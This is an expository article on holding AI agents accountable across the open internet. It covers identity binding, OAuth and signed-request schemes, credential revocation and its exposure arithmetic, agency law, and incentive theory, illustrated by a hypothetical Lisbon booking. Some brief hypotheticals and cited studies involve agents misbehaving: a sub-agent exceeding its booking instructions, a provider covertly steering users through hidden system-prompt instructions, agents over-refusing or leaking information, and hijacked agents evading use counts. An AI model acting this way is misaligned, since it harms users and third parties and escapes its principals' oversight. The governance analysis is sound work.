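# Tying AI agents to accountable parties across the internet: revocation, incentives and reputation scores

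## What it means to tie an AI agent to an accountable party

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks in an open-ended environment, such as making phone calls or buying goods on the web. Most current agents are language models connected to tools, which are programs that search, send messages, fill in forms or move money. Agents therefore deal with third parties as well as their users, and these dealings sometimes harm people. Those harmed have no claim against the agent itself, because it is not a legal entity. Tying an agent to an accountable party means creating, before any harm occurs, a link from the agent's actions to a person or organisation that can be held responsible for them.

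Companies can already tie agents to accountable parties fairly well when the agents work inside their own systems. On the open internet, where one agent may deal with several firms that share no administrator, three problems remain open: withdrawing an agent's authority everywhere that others accept it, giving the parties behind agents a reason to behave well, and scoring agents by their past conduct.

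Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and four nights in a hotel, for at most €900. The agent buys the ticket directly from the airline. It hands the hotel search to a sub-agent that another firm runs, and the sub-agent reserves a non-refundable room for fourteen nights. The traveller goes home on the fifth day and disputes the charge. The hotel now has an empty room, an unpaid bill and a server log entry recording the booking.

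The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent acts as an instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory, tools and history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for shared systems that would govern agents from the outside, compares instances to the numbered processes of an operating system. The difference between an instance and the whole product matters to the hotel because thousands of other travellers may use the same product, and banning it would mostly affect people who did nothing wrong. An accountable party is a legal person whom a court or a contract can compel to answer for what the agent did. This is often the principal, but here it may well be the firm that runs the sub-agent, and the company that supplied the traveller's agent could share the blame.

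A credential is a digital statement of who an agent is or what it may do. The issuer signs it and can withdraw it. The airline and the hotel are relying parties because each decides whether to accept a credential. The traveller gave authority to the agent, which gave authority to the sub-agent. This sequence of grants is the delegation chain. The hotel, at the end of the chain, has dealt only with the sub-agent.

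### Identity binding

Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding to mean authenticating a legal identity, for instance by checking a passport or a company registration, and then linking it to an agent instance or its actions. Neither step requires publishing the identity. An intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers share subscriber details in criminal investigations. Or a business dealing with the agent could learn only that a real person stands behind it. Chan and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" how anyone would provide such an intermediary for agents.

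Binding an AI agent to an accountable party should help in three ways. It should make misuse harder to hide, including Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. It should make strangers more willing to deal with the agent, because they know where to seek recourse; passengers get into strangers' cars partly because the ride-hailing company has checked the drivers. It should also make existing law easier to apply, because the binding is evidence that the agent made a contract for a particular principal. These benefits are plausible, but the case for them rests on analogies with licence plates and ride-hailing, not on measurements of how agents behave.

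Chan and colleagues acknowledge substantial limits to binding. It requires collecting personal data, which attackers can steal. Losing anonymity, or even the threat of losing it, can endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas, so Chan and colleagues do not want binding in every application. The link can also break, because anyone who handles a file can strip identity data from its metadata and can sometimes remove watermarks too. Some actions, such as single mouse clicks, are probably too small to link to anybody. Binding also does not settle who is to blame, since an employee, a manager who reviews the agent's work and the employer may each be partly responsible. Even with a perfect binding, the hotel would know where to send its letter, but the parties would still have to settle who owes for the ten unused nights.

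### How the tie is made today

Four kinds of tie exist in 2026, at very different stages of adoption. The list below orders them from easiest to hardest to abuse. Ranking them by how much they reveal about the people involved would give a different order, and that difference is important.

In the crudest arrangement, the agent logs in as the traveller. It uses a browser with the traveller's password or open session, and the airline's records show a customer clicking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes a widely used login standard, calls this impersonation and describes the resulting log as a black hole for accountability. The login proves that whoever made the booking had access to the traveller's account, but not whether it was a human or a program, which program it was, or what limits the traveller had set. The login may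 not even identify a legal person, since some services have only a pseudonym for their users.

A better tie uses OAuth, the standard behind prompts to let one app use a customer's account at another service. Once the customer agrees, a server issues an access token, which the app presents instead of a password. South recommends a form of token with two identifiers, one for the user who delegated authority (the "sub" field) and one for the agent (the "act" field). The airline's log then records the user and the agent separately, and the token limits the agent to the kinds of action the user approved.

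Such a token proves that the user allowed this software to do certain kinds of thing. It does not prove that the user wanted this purchase, and it usually identifies the software but not the running copy. Sharif (2026) writes in *Agent Identity Framework* that "OAuth authenticates the container," meaning that the standard recognises the registered app, while a language model inside the app makes decisions that nobody listed in advance. Sharif works for a security vendor, and the document is one author's draft with no formal standing, but the complaint seems right. Chan and colleagues make a related complaint, that OAuth tokens belong to a single service. The airline's token therefore cannot connect the agent's conduct there with its conduct at the hotel, or connect the sub-agent with the agent that engaged it.

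Engineers have proposed fixes. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) would have the consent request name the specific agent and would require that agent to be authenticated before the server issues the token, but the draft expired in February 2026. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the field that the hotel lacks in the Lisbon case, a record of every hop from one agent to the next.

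Web Bot Auth instead puts the proof into each web request. The platform that runs the agent signs the request with a private key. A header gives a web address where the platform publishes the matching public keys, and the hotel's server fetches those keys to check the signature. The hotel and the platform need no earlier relationship. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the private key for one of the public keys at that address, and it lets the hotel recognise the same address next time. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

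The signature does not identify the traveller, because the protocol forbids tying a signing key to a particular human. It may not cover the booking details either. The signature must cover the site's name or the page's address, but it covers the body of the message, where a booking form's details normally sit, only if the platform adds an optional digest. Without the digest, the hotel could show that the platform had signed a request to its site, but not that the request asked for fourteen nights.

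Web Bot Auth is also deliberately narrow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it in October 2025. The group's charter excludes authenticating the end user, interfaces between agents, and tracking or assigning reputation, so it doesn't cover the handover from agent to sub-agent. The group had planned to submit an authentication standard for approval by the end of April 2026, but at the start of July the proposal by Meunier and Major was still an individual draft.

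The most demanding tie, BAID, aims to prove both who is operating an agent and what code it is running. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, start from a weakness in every tie that depends on a key: a thief who has the agent's key can run different code and still produce valid signatures. Their remedy works in stages:

1. The user passes an identity check and registers the agent on a blockchain, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of its program and its settings.
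2. The user's device photographs the operator's face, reduces the image to a vector of 128 numbers, $v_c$, and compares it with a stored vector, $v_s$. The check succeeds if the two point in nearly the same direction, that is, if $\frac{v_c \cdot v_s}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_s\|} \ge \tau$ for a chosen threshold $\tau$.
3. The agent proves that its local settings match the registered fingerprint.
4. The program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that a given program ran correctly without disclosing its private inputs. Each step's proof includes a check of the proof before it, so nobody can reorder or replace a step unnoticed.

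The user also signs a credential that sets out the agent's task and permissions. In principle, the hotel could then check that a registered person's agent, running registered code, had permission to make this booking.

Two gaps remain even if everything works. First, the formula holds for any two similar vectors, including a stolen template compared with itself, so the device has to establish that a live face was in front of the camera. Second, the language model usually runs on another company's server. BAID can show that an answer came from that server and that the agent's program processed it as written, but not whether the answer was sensible or why the model said fourteen.

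On an ordinary Apple M1 computer, generating a proof took 15 seconds for the face check, 31 seconds for the settings check, and about 38 to 40 seconds for each turn of the agent's work. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. At that rate, a booking that needed twenty turns would spend about thirteen minutes on proofs. Lin and colleagues built and timed the prototype themselves, and their experiments measured resource use and speed but did not test it against attackers.

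### One trust domain and many

A trust domain is a system in which a single authority, typically one company's identity provider, authenticates and authorises everyone. South finds existing tools adequate within a single trust domain. The paper's example is an office assistant that queries the customer database, updates a project tracker and reads the internal knowledge base. These services share an identity provider, policies and administrators, who can see what the agent did and remove it. If the traveller's employer had owned the agent, the sub-agent and the hotel, it could have dealt with the fourteen nights internally.

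The Lisbon trip has no such authority. The airline, the hotel and the sub-agent's firm each run their own identity system, and none has reason to treat another's as the source of truth. Some corporate systems vouch for a program because they control the machines it runs on, but this gives little assurance to an outsider who cannot inspect those machines. The hotel would also have to verify the whole delegation chain back to the traveller and confirm that each grant was no wider than the one before it. Certain token formats let an agent narrow its own authority and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This suits fast-moving agents, but the issuer may not know who holds authority when it needs to withdraw it. South calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved". Vendors are also building proprietary agent identities that do not work well with one another.

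*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) lists existing parts, including the "act" field, that engineers could use to build something better. In another approach, one domain exchanges a token from another domain for its own and keeps the names of the original user and agent. Either way, the hotel has to trust an issuer it does not control.

Practice seems to lag well behind these designs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting language models to outside tools, initially handled growth by letting any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. South objects that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer, an organisation or any other accountable party. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and reports that 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity verification. However, Sharif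 is promoting a remedy, and the figure mostly concerns whether agents can trust servers, so it is only indirect evidence on whether servers can trust agents.

South's analysis is an expert reading of standards and contains no field measurements, but the distinction it draws is useful. "Internet scale" here means the number of independent authorities, regardless of how many agents there are. A company with a million agents under one administrator has an easier problem than a traveller whose trip involves three firms.

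### Why the three problems depend on each other

Suppose the hotel traces the booking to the firm behind the sub-agent and refuses the sub-agent's credential. One hotel's refusal does the firm little harm. Exclusion becomes a sanction only when the other relying parties also stop accepting the sub-agent, and they need to do so soon because it can keep booking rooms during the exposure window. This window is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the last time anyone accepts it. A threat of exclusion is therefore about as credible as the revocation system used to enforce it.

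The hotel could publish a complaint instead. Other hotels can use it only if they recognise the same party when it returns, but in Web Bot Auth a platform can drop its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major say they do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want to be recognised. Whitewashing, or shedding a bad record by returning under a new identity, is therefore easy. Binding to a legal identity would make it harder, if the complaint attaches to the legal person as well as to the web address.

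Both remedies need someone to run them. An issuer has to publish its withdrawals, each hotel has to check for them, and somebody has to collect complaints and weed out the false ones. Much of the benefit goes to the next hotel. Chan and colleagues note that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, so early adopters do the work for little benefit. They think digital platforms are likely to be crucial for identity binding, because customers may engage more with platforms that require it and platforms may want it as a defence against fake accounts. Their example is a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by streaming machine-generated music through fake accounts. A hotel with one unpaid room has much less reason to build such a system.

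## Theory of revocation: why withdrawn authority lingers

The airline, the hotel and the sub-agent's firm share no database where the traveller could end the agent's authority by changing one entry. Each relies on a credential, which is a copy of a decision the issuer made earlier, and a new decision does not alter the copies already in circulation. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a familiar problem in computer hardware. When several processors keep their own copies of a value and one of them changes it, chip designers have to decide how the change reaches the others. Credential designers face much the same decision, and all of the usual solutions have drawbacks.

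### How a relying party finds out

Each time the hotel receives a booking request, it can send the credential's identifier to the issuer and wait for a yes or no. A revocation then takes effect on the agent's next request. But every action has to wait for the issuer's reply, and the issuer's workload grows with everything agents do. A billion agents making two calls a second would generate two billion queries a second. The issuer also learns which businesses the agent deals with and when, which gives it a record of the traveller's trip. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), a design for a worldwide index of agents, addresses a similar leak that occurs when someone looks up an agent's details. It would let people make such lookups through third parties, which would add an estimated 30 to 60 milliseconds.

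Downloading a list protects privacy better. The issuer publishes the status of all its credentials and the hotel periodically downloads a new copy, so the issuer can see that the hotel fetched the list but not which agent it was checking. One current format, the World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List, gives each credential one bit in a long string, and the issuer flips that bit to revoke the credential. A billion credentials would need 125 megabytes before compression. Issuers can split the list into smaller ones, but a very short list makes it easier to tell which agent the hotel is checking. The hotel can also keep checking credentials during a brief outage at the issuer. However, it will not learn of a revocation until it next downloads the list.

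The issuer can also send out notices itself. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version of the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing security events between systems. The issuer, called the transmitter, sends events to the hotel, called the receiver, through a subscription called a stream. South expects this framework to carry revocations in nearly real time. It creates little traffic, since the issuer sends something only when a credential's status changes. Privacy is harder to protect, because either the issuer tells the hotel about every agent it revokes, including agents the hotel has never dealt with, or the hotel tells the issuer which agents it wants notices about.

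Pushed notices also require the two sides to know each other in advance. *OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2024), which sets out rules for using the framework, requires a receiver to have the transmitter's authorisation to create a stream. That suits a company and its software suppliers, but a hotel that accepts agents from anywhere would have to subscribe to every issuer whose agents might turn up. With 1,000 issuers and 100,000 hotels, that makes 100 million streams. A receiver can also easily mistake a broken stream for one with no new notices, so *caep-interop* (OpenID Foundation, 2026), a later version of the same profile, requires transmitters to support a check that the stream still works.

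Finally, the issuer can hand out credentials that expire quickly and refuse to renew them. The hotel then needs only a clock and the issuer's public key to check a credential. It contacts nobody, so the issuer doesn't learn where the agent goes. The agent still depends on the issuer, but only once per credential lifetime, and a short outage matters only if it falls at renewal time. Between renewals, though, a revocation has no effect. Raskar and colleagues write that credentials lasting under five minutes "allow sub-second revocation", but a five-minute lifetime on its own only allows revocation within five minutes. Their design also includes a status list and, outside the index, a document about each agent that its publisher can update often, and these might allow faster revocation.

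### The arithmetic of exposure

If an agent makes $v$ calls a second and relying parties may accept its credential for up to $T$ seconds after revocation, the agent can make at most $v \times T$ calls without authority. Parakhin calls this product the velocity vulnerability. It explains why a delay that hardly mattered for people matters for software. In a sixty-second window, a person clicking once a second can take 60 actions, while a program making 10,000 calls a second can make 600,000 calls.

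For an agent making two calls a second, the worst cases are as follows.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Calls accepted after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential, no status check | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| One-hour credential, status cached for five minutes | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Three one-hour tokens derived in sequence, no cap on expiry | 3 hours | 21,600 |
| Three one-hour tokens derived in sequence, each capped by its parent's expiry | 1 hour | 7,200 |

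These figures are maximums. If a revocation is equally likely to come at any point in a one-hour credential's life, the average exposure is half an hour, or 3,600 calls. This counts how many calls an agent could make, not the damage they would do, since most might be harmless price checks and a single one could be a bank transfer.

The three-hour case arises when one party exchanges its token for another. Suppose the traveller revokes the agent's authority just after the agent receives a one-hour token. Just before that token expires, someone exchanges it for a second one-hour token, and just before the second expires, someone exchanges it for a third. This can happen only if the servers making the exchanges don't know about the revocation, which is quite likely if they belong to different firms. In general, the exposure can last as long as all the token lifetimes in the chain added together.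 The simple remedy is to let no token outlive the one it came from. But Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a vendor's guide to the standard for such exchanges, warns that the standard leaves out details needed for security, so the hotel can't assume that a server somewhere up the chain applies this limit.

Shortening every credential looks like the obvious answer, until someone has to issue them. A population of $N$ credentials, each lasting $T$ seconds, needs $N/T$ issuances a second. A billion credentials renewed every five minutes need about 3.3 million issuances a second, against roughly 280,000 if they last an hour. Multiplying the issuing load by the calls exposed gives

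$$\frac{N}{T} \times vT = Nv,$$

and $T$ drops out. Halving the exposure always doubles the load, so no lifetime improves both. Many issuers would share the work and idle agents need no renewals, so 3.3 million is a ceiling. On the other hand, Raskar and colleagues plan for trillions of agents, and each trillion would multiply that ceiling by a thousand.

### When the issuer does not answer

Sooner or later the hotel will try to check a credential and get no reply. It must then either accept or refuse the agent. Browsers have long faced the same choice with website certificates. If the hotel accepts, it may let in an agent whose authority ended an hour ago. If it refuses, it turns away honest customers because of another company's fault, and an outage at one large issuer could block agents carrying its credentials at every business that checks them.

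Accepting unchecked agents during an outage works well against faults but badly against attackers, who are a large part of the reason for having revocation. Suppose issuers have revoked one credential in 10,000, and wrongly turning away a guest costs the hotel €20. If the outage is an accident, accepting unchecked agents is cheaper on average unless each revoked one does more than about €200,000 of damage. But a thief with a stolen credential can get in unchecked by flooding the issuer with traffic or blocking the hotel's connection to it. If one in a hundred of the agents that arrive during outages has a revoked credential, the break-even damage falls to about €2,000.

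Refusing requests whenever the issuer can't be reached lets anyone who can take the issuer offline shut down all its customers. An issuer can make a similar mistake by waiting for every holder to acknowledge a revocation before treating it as complete. As Parakhin points out, a single offline holder then prevents the revocation from completing.

The hotel can use different rules for different requests. It could answer questions about prices without a check, and hold a room but wait for the issuer's reply before charging for it. Parakhin similarly assigns immediate notices to financial operations and expiring credentials to bulk updates of customer records. This limits the damage from either error, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are easy to undo, and that may depend on the hotel's rates, as with the non-refundable room in Lisbon.

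### Authority that travels offline

So far each new credential has come from an issuer, or at least from a server that could have refused. Tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on by itself remove that step. One such format, the macaroon, dates from 2014. The issuer starts from a secret key $k$ and computes a tag

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier}),$$

where HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a message and that nobody can practically run backwards. To add the restriction $c_1$, say "hotels only", the traveller's agent computes

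$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$$

and gives the sub-agent the identifier, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$. The sub-agent can add a further restriction in the same way. It cannot remove "hotels only", because that would take $s_0$. A service that knows $k$ recomputes the tags from the beginning and compares the result. Biscuits, a newer format, achieve something similar with public-key signatures, so a relying party needs only the issuer's public key.

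This ensures that authority only ever shrinks as it moves along the chain, but it makes it hard for the traveller to take that authority back. The issuer can record that the agent's authority has ended, but it doesn't know the sub-agent exists, and the hotel can verify the sub-agent's token without contacting the issuer. The revocation therefore reaches neither the sub-agent nor the hotel. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) says that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver can validate every aspect of a token. Token exchange through a central server is slower at every step, but, as South observes, it makes revocation simpler.

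The same proposal discusses some repairs. Each token could contain a reference to its parent, and the hotel could check every ancestor back to the original grant. The traveller could then revoke one branch without affecting the others, but the delay and the chance of getting no answer both grow with the number of hops. If four ancestors each depend on a separate issuer that is available 99.9 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all four answer only about 99.6 percent of the time. An accumulator, a short cryptographic value that represents the whole set of valid tokens, avoids the need to check each ancestor. Once the issuer removes a token from the set, a check of that token against the updated value fails. Although the value is short, the hotel still needs the latest version, so the age of its copy still matters.

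*AIP* (2026), a protocol that uses chains of Biscuits to record delegation between agents, takes the simplest approach. Its first version has no revocation infrastructure, relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and leaves the rest to a second version. This is defensible for low-stakes, reversible tasks, but the agent making two calls a second could still make nearly 7,200 calls before its token expires.

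### Limiting uses instead of minutes

South suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses, and Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, develops the idea. The issuer grants the agent $n$ operations. Once the agent has used them, it must request more, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's authority. The agent can therefore perform at most $n$ operations after revocation, however fast it runs.

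Parakhin simulated a sales agent making 100 calls per tick (the simulation's unit of time) and revoked its authority at the start. A credential lasting 60 ticks allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, and one that the agent rechecked every 23 ticks allowed 2,400. A pushed notice that took five ticks to arrive allowed 500. A credential limited to 50 uses allowed 50. If each renewal takes one tick, Parakhin's formula gives an overhead of 2 percent at 50 uses per credential and 10 percent at 10 uses.

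The simulated results match the theory exactly because the simulated agent runs at a constant speed. The program just multiplies 100 by 60 to get 6,000, as Parakhin more or less acknowledges. The match confirms the formulas but offers no evidence about real networks.

A second simulation is more informative because the use limit did worst. Ten slower agents in a payment chain three levels deep acted on about half of all ticks. After revocation, they performed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations with a limit of 60 uses, 29.9 with expiring credentials that happened to have 20 ticks left, and 14.9 with pushed notices. Revoked authority also stayed usable longer under the use limit than under expiry, because a use limit doesn't restrict how long a credential lasts. An agent that makes one call a day could keep using a 50-use credential for seven weeks. It seems better to limit both time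 and uses, so that the exposure is the smaller of $vT$ and $n$.

The limit still has two weaknesses. It applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 uses each have 500 between them. As Parakhin notes, whoever controls a compromised agent can also choose the 50 most damaging operations. At the hotel, an attacker could make 50 unauthorised bookings, which would do real damage, instead of 50 harmless price checks.

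Whether a use limit works also depends on who keeps the count. In Parakhin's pseudocode, the simulated agent keeps it and always reports honestly, but someone who hijacked a real agent could stop counting. If the relying parties count, the airline and the hotel must share a running total, or the agent can use its full allowance at each of them. If the issuer counts, the hotel has to contact it at every use, which brings back the delay and loss of privacy that use limits are supposed to avoid. Inside one company, a gateway that all requests pass through could keep the count, but the problem looks unsolved between strangers.

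A limit on calls also cannot erase what an agent has already learned. In Parakhin's example, an agent that read 50 records before losing its credential still has their contents.

### What the law leaves standing

Even a perfect technical revocation might not free the traveller from the agent's bookings. The common law of agency distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has granted, from ostensible or apparent authority, which a third party may reasonably infer from the principal's behaviour. Revocation ends actual authority, but a principal who has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to a third party who deals with that agent in good faith and without notice of the change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1879 English case *Drew v Nunn*, in which the principal's insanity had ended his agent's authority. He was still liable to a trader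 who did not know this, because he had earlier presented the agent as authorised.

Suppose the traveller has stayed at the Lisbon hotel ten times, booking through the same agent and paying each time. The traveller revokes the agent's authority on Monday, and the agent books a room on Tuesday. If the hotel hasn't heard about the revocation, it has a decent argument that the traveller owes for the room. The argument would be weaker on a first visit, since the traveller has done less to suggest that the agent speaks for them. The traveller's legal exposure can continue after the technical revocation because it depends on what the hotel knew and could reasonably believe.

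Blycha and colleagues propose to deliver the missing notice automatically, as part of a wider scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry lists each agent under the name of an identified legal person or organisation. Participating businesses run a software checkpoint that examines an agent's credential before each act. When the principal revokes an agent's authority, the system sends a notice to the checkpoints and then records the revocation in the registry. A contract between the parties can provide that a revocation sent this way counts as notice from the time of recording, and can specify who bears any loss in the interval. Timestamps show when the principal revoked the authority and when each checkpoint received the notice.

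AULA informs the hotel through a pushed notice backed by an expiry date, and it has the delays of both. Blycha and colleagues accept that a business which misses the notice may go on relying on the credential until it expires. AULA also adds a legal consequence, and the parties can check a log instead of arguing about what a night clerk knew. That seems a real gain, though it may only change who bears the loss. If the hotel's connection fails just before the notice arrives, a clause that counts notice from the time of recording could leave the hotel paying for a booking it had no means of refusing.

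The scheme is weakest on the open internet, where the hotel may have no contract or past dealings with the sub-agent's firm. Blycha and colleagues say that whether a registry entry gives notice to outsiders depends on legislation. A checkpoint also doesn't help if the agent logs in to an ordinary booking site with the traveller's password, because the agent then presents no credential to check. The team has not yet published the detailed protocol, a full account of the attacks it should withstand, or the results of simulations now running. For now, AULA is a promising template for companies that already trade with one another, and they could write much of it into an ordinary contract.

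### Who may order a revocation

Everything above assumes that the revocation is justified. That is easy to establish when the traveller withdraws their own grant. It is harder when the hotel, stuck with fourteen nights, asks an issuer to withdraw the sub-agent's credential everywhere. The sub-agent's firm may reply that it did exactly what the traveller's agent requested. The issuer then has a server log and two incompatible accounts, and one of the parties may be its paying customer. The hotel can refuse to deal with the sub-agent itself, but whether its complaint should also exclude the sub-agent from other hotels is a question about power that can't be resolved by sending revocation notices faster.

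Under AULA, many parties could claim a say in revocation. It may follow from an instruction by the accountable principal, a finding of breach, a decision by a binding authority, a change in legal status, or an agent copying itself without registration. A machine can check some of these triggers, but someone has to judge whether a breach has occurred.

The standard of proof matters more when revocation is automated. In another of Parakhin's simulations, an agent suddenly speeds up, a program lowers its trust score, and a score below 0.4 triggers revocation with no human decision. Parakhin treats the burst as misconduct and leaves the effect of other thresholds for later work. But an honest agent would also speed up when rebooking a family after a cancelled flight. With a billion agents in use, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each day would cut off 10,000 honest agents. Faster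 and wider revocation makes such errors more harmful, because a mistake that once stopped an agent at one website would stop it everywhere within seconds.

An appeal before revocation protects the innocent but lengthens the exposure window. The contracts in AULA can require a notice period or a chance to put things right first. One day's notice would give the agent making two calls a second another 172,800 calls. An appeal afterwards keeps the window short but leaves a wrongly accused traveller stranded in the meantime. As a compromise, Blycha and colleagues allow the system to narrow what the agent may do first, for example by letting it change existing bookings but not make new ones. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and find that few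 documented deployments reliably make actions traceable, bounded and contestable all at once. People should arguably have a comparable right to contest an agent's removal.

The severity of the sanction also matters. South distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity, because a compromised agent that keeps its registration remains a dormant threat. Removal is safer if the accusation is true but much harder to repair if it is false. AULA goes further by having the registrar refuse new registrations from anyone whose agents' registrations have been revoked. This would make whitewashing difficult, but a single mistaken revocation could shut a person out of every business that admits only registered agents.

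## Theory of incentives: when good conduct pays the party behind an agent

Revocation limits the damage after an agent has misbehaved, while incentives should make misbehaviour less likely. But incentives have to work in two separate relationships. The traveller needs a loyal agent that looks for a good hotel at a fair price, and the hotel needs honest dealing from the traveller and everyone acting for the traveller. An agent can serve the traveller and still fail the hotels, for example by reserving rooms at six hotels and cancelling five just before the deadline, which leaves those five with empty rooms. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training agents to be loyal to the principal except where their actions would break the law, but that exception wouldn't help the five hotels because the cancellations are legal.

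### Loyalty to the principal

Economists study loyalty as the principal-agent problem. Anyone who delegates a task relies on somebody whose aims or information differ from their own, and this has a cost. Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account divides the cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees, and the loss that remains because the agent still chooses differently from the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this account to AI agents. A traveller who has an agent book a room could monitor it by reading every page it looked at, but that might take as much work as booking the room themselves.

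Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that users lack information both before and after an agent does its work. Users have difficulty telling beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised task, and may have difficulty telling afterwards whether it did the task well. A contract also cannot settle everything in advance. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without specifying which methods are off limits. The traveller's instruction had a similar gap. It set a limit of €900 but did not mention refunds, and an agent looking for the lowest price would naturally choose a non-refundable rate.

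Human agents are often disloyal because they want leisure or perks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an AI agent has no such interests, but the company providing it has interests of its own. Suppose one hotel costs €800 and pays no commission, while an equally good one costs €880 and pays the provider 10 percent. Steering the traveller to the second hotel earns the provider €88 and costs the traveller €80. The traveller never hears of the cheaper hotel, so the provider's reputation doesn't suffer. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that a company could steer users this way through secret instructions in the system prompt, the text a language model receives before any user request.

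The law handles similar conflicts among human agents through fiduciary duties, such as a lawyer's duty to put the client's interests first. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) call for legislation that would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. These companies would have to disclose commissions and could not steer users towards partners against the users' interests. They would need the user's consent before using the data they collected for anything beyond the user's task, and before certain high-stakes actions. The writers think disclosure alone is too weak, because users can't see the options an agent rejected. They want a statute because the common law treats software as a tool and probably wouldn't treat the company behind it as the user's agent.

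There are reasons to doubt that this would work. According to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, an older proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, so the simple principal-agent pair that the law assumes doesn't exist. Enforcement would also be difficult. Few people would sue over €80 even if they knew about the loss, and Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users can't see the breach and usually lose little by it.

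Older rules also assume that the two sides have different agents. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* gives the example of an estate agent, who cannot represent both the buyer and the seller. It isn't obvious how to apply such a rule when one company's model runs both the traveller's agent and the hotel's.

A provider could instead compete on loyalty and charge the user directly. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a travel agent built to resist hidden kickbacks. This business model removes the provider's motive for disloyalty, but a loyal agent is still technically difficult to build. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models and found a persistent trade-off between leaking information to the other side and refusing too much.

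### Who can feel a penalty

Fines do not deter software. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that an agent has no assets to pay a judgment. An agent can control a digital wallet, but emptying it hurts only the person who would otherwise have had the money.

A penalty can improve an agent's conduct only if it reaches someone who can change that conduct. The user can rewrite the agent's instructions, the company that deploys it can narrow its permissions, and the developer can retrain the model. If the user has to pay for a fault in the model, the developer is affected only when enough users switch to a competitor.

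Economic models of reputation usually describe an "agent" that weighs future income against a quick theft. For AI agents, it makes more sense to read "agent" as the party that controls the software and keeps its profits. An AI model might imitate such reasoning if trained to maximise income, but the theory requires only a person or firm that wants money and can decide what the AI agent does.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

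A penalty has little effect on a party that can escape it by whitewashing, or returning under a new name. In the standard analysis, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can replace their name for free.

In the model, players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. In every period a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for $1/\alpha$ periods on average. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

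When names are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating whoever cheated in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. That works in theory, but one malicious player or one mistyped command would then end cooperation for the whole community.

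The remaining option is to treat newcomers badly. Suppose an established player who meets a newcomer cheats with probability $q$, and the newcomer is expected to put up with it. Leaving aside mistakes, and assuming a large population, a newcomer can expect $1 - 2q(1-\alpha)$ in the first period and an established player can expect $1 + q\alpha$. The difference is $q(2-\alpha)$. An established player who cheats another gains 1 immediately and then, with probability $1-\alpha$, is still around to suffer as a newcomer. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

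$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q \ge 1.$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period, $q$ has to be about 0.58, so established players must take advantage of newcomers in more than half of their meetings with them, although most of those newcomers have done nothing wrong. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1. The average loss to the community is $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of what full cooperation would yield, which is about 5 percent when a tenth of the players leave each period and 14 percent when a quarter do.

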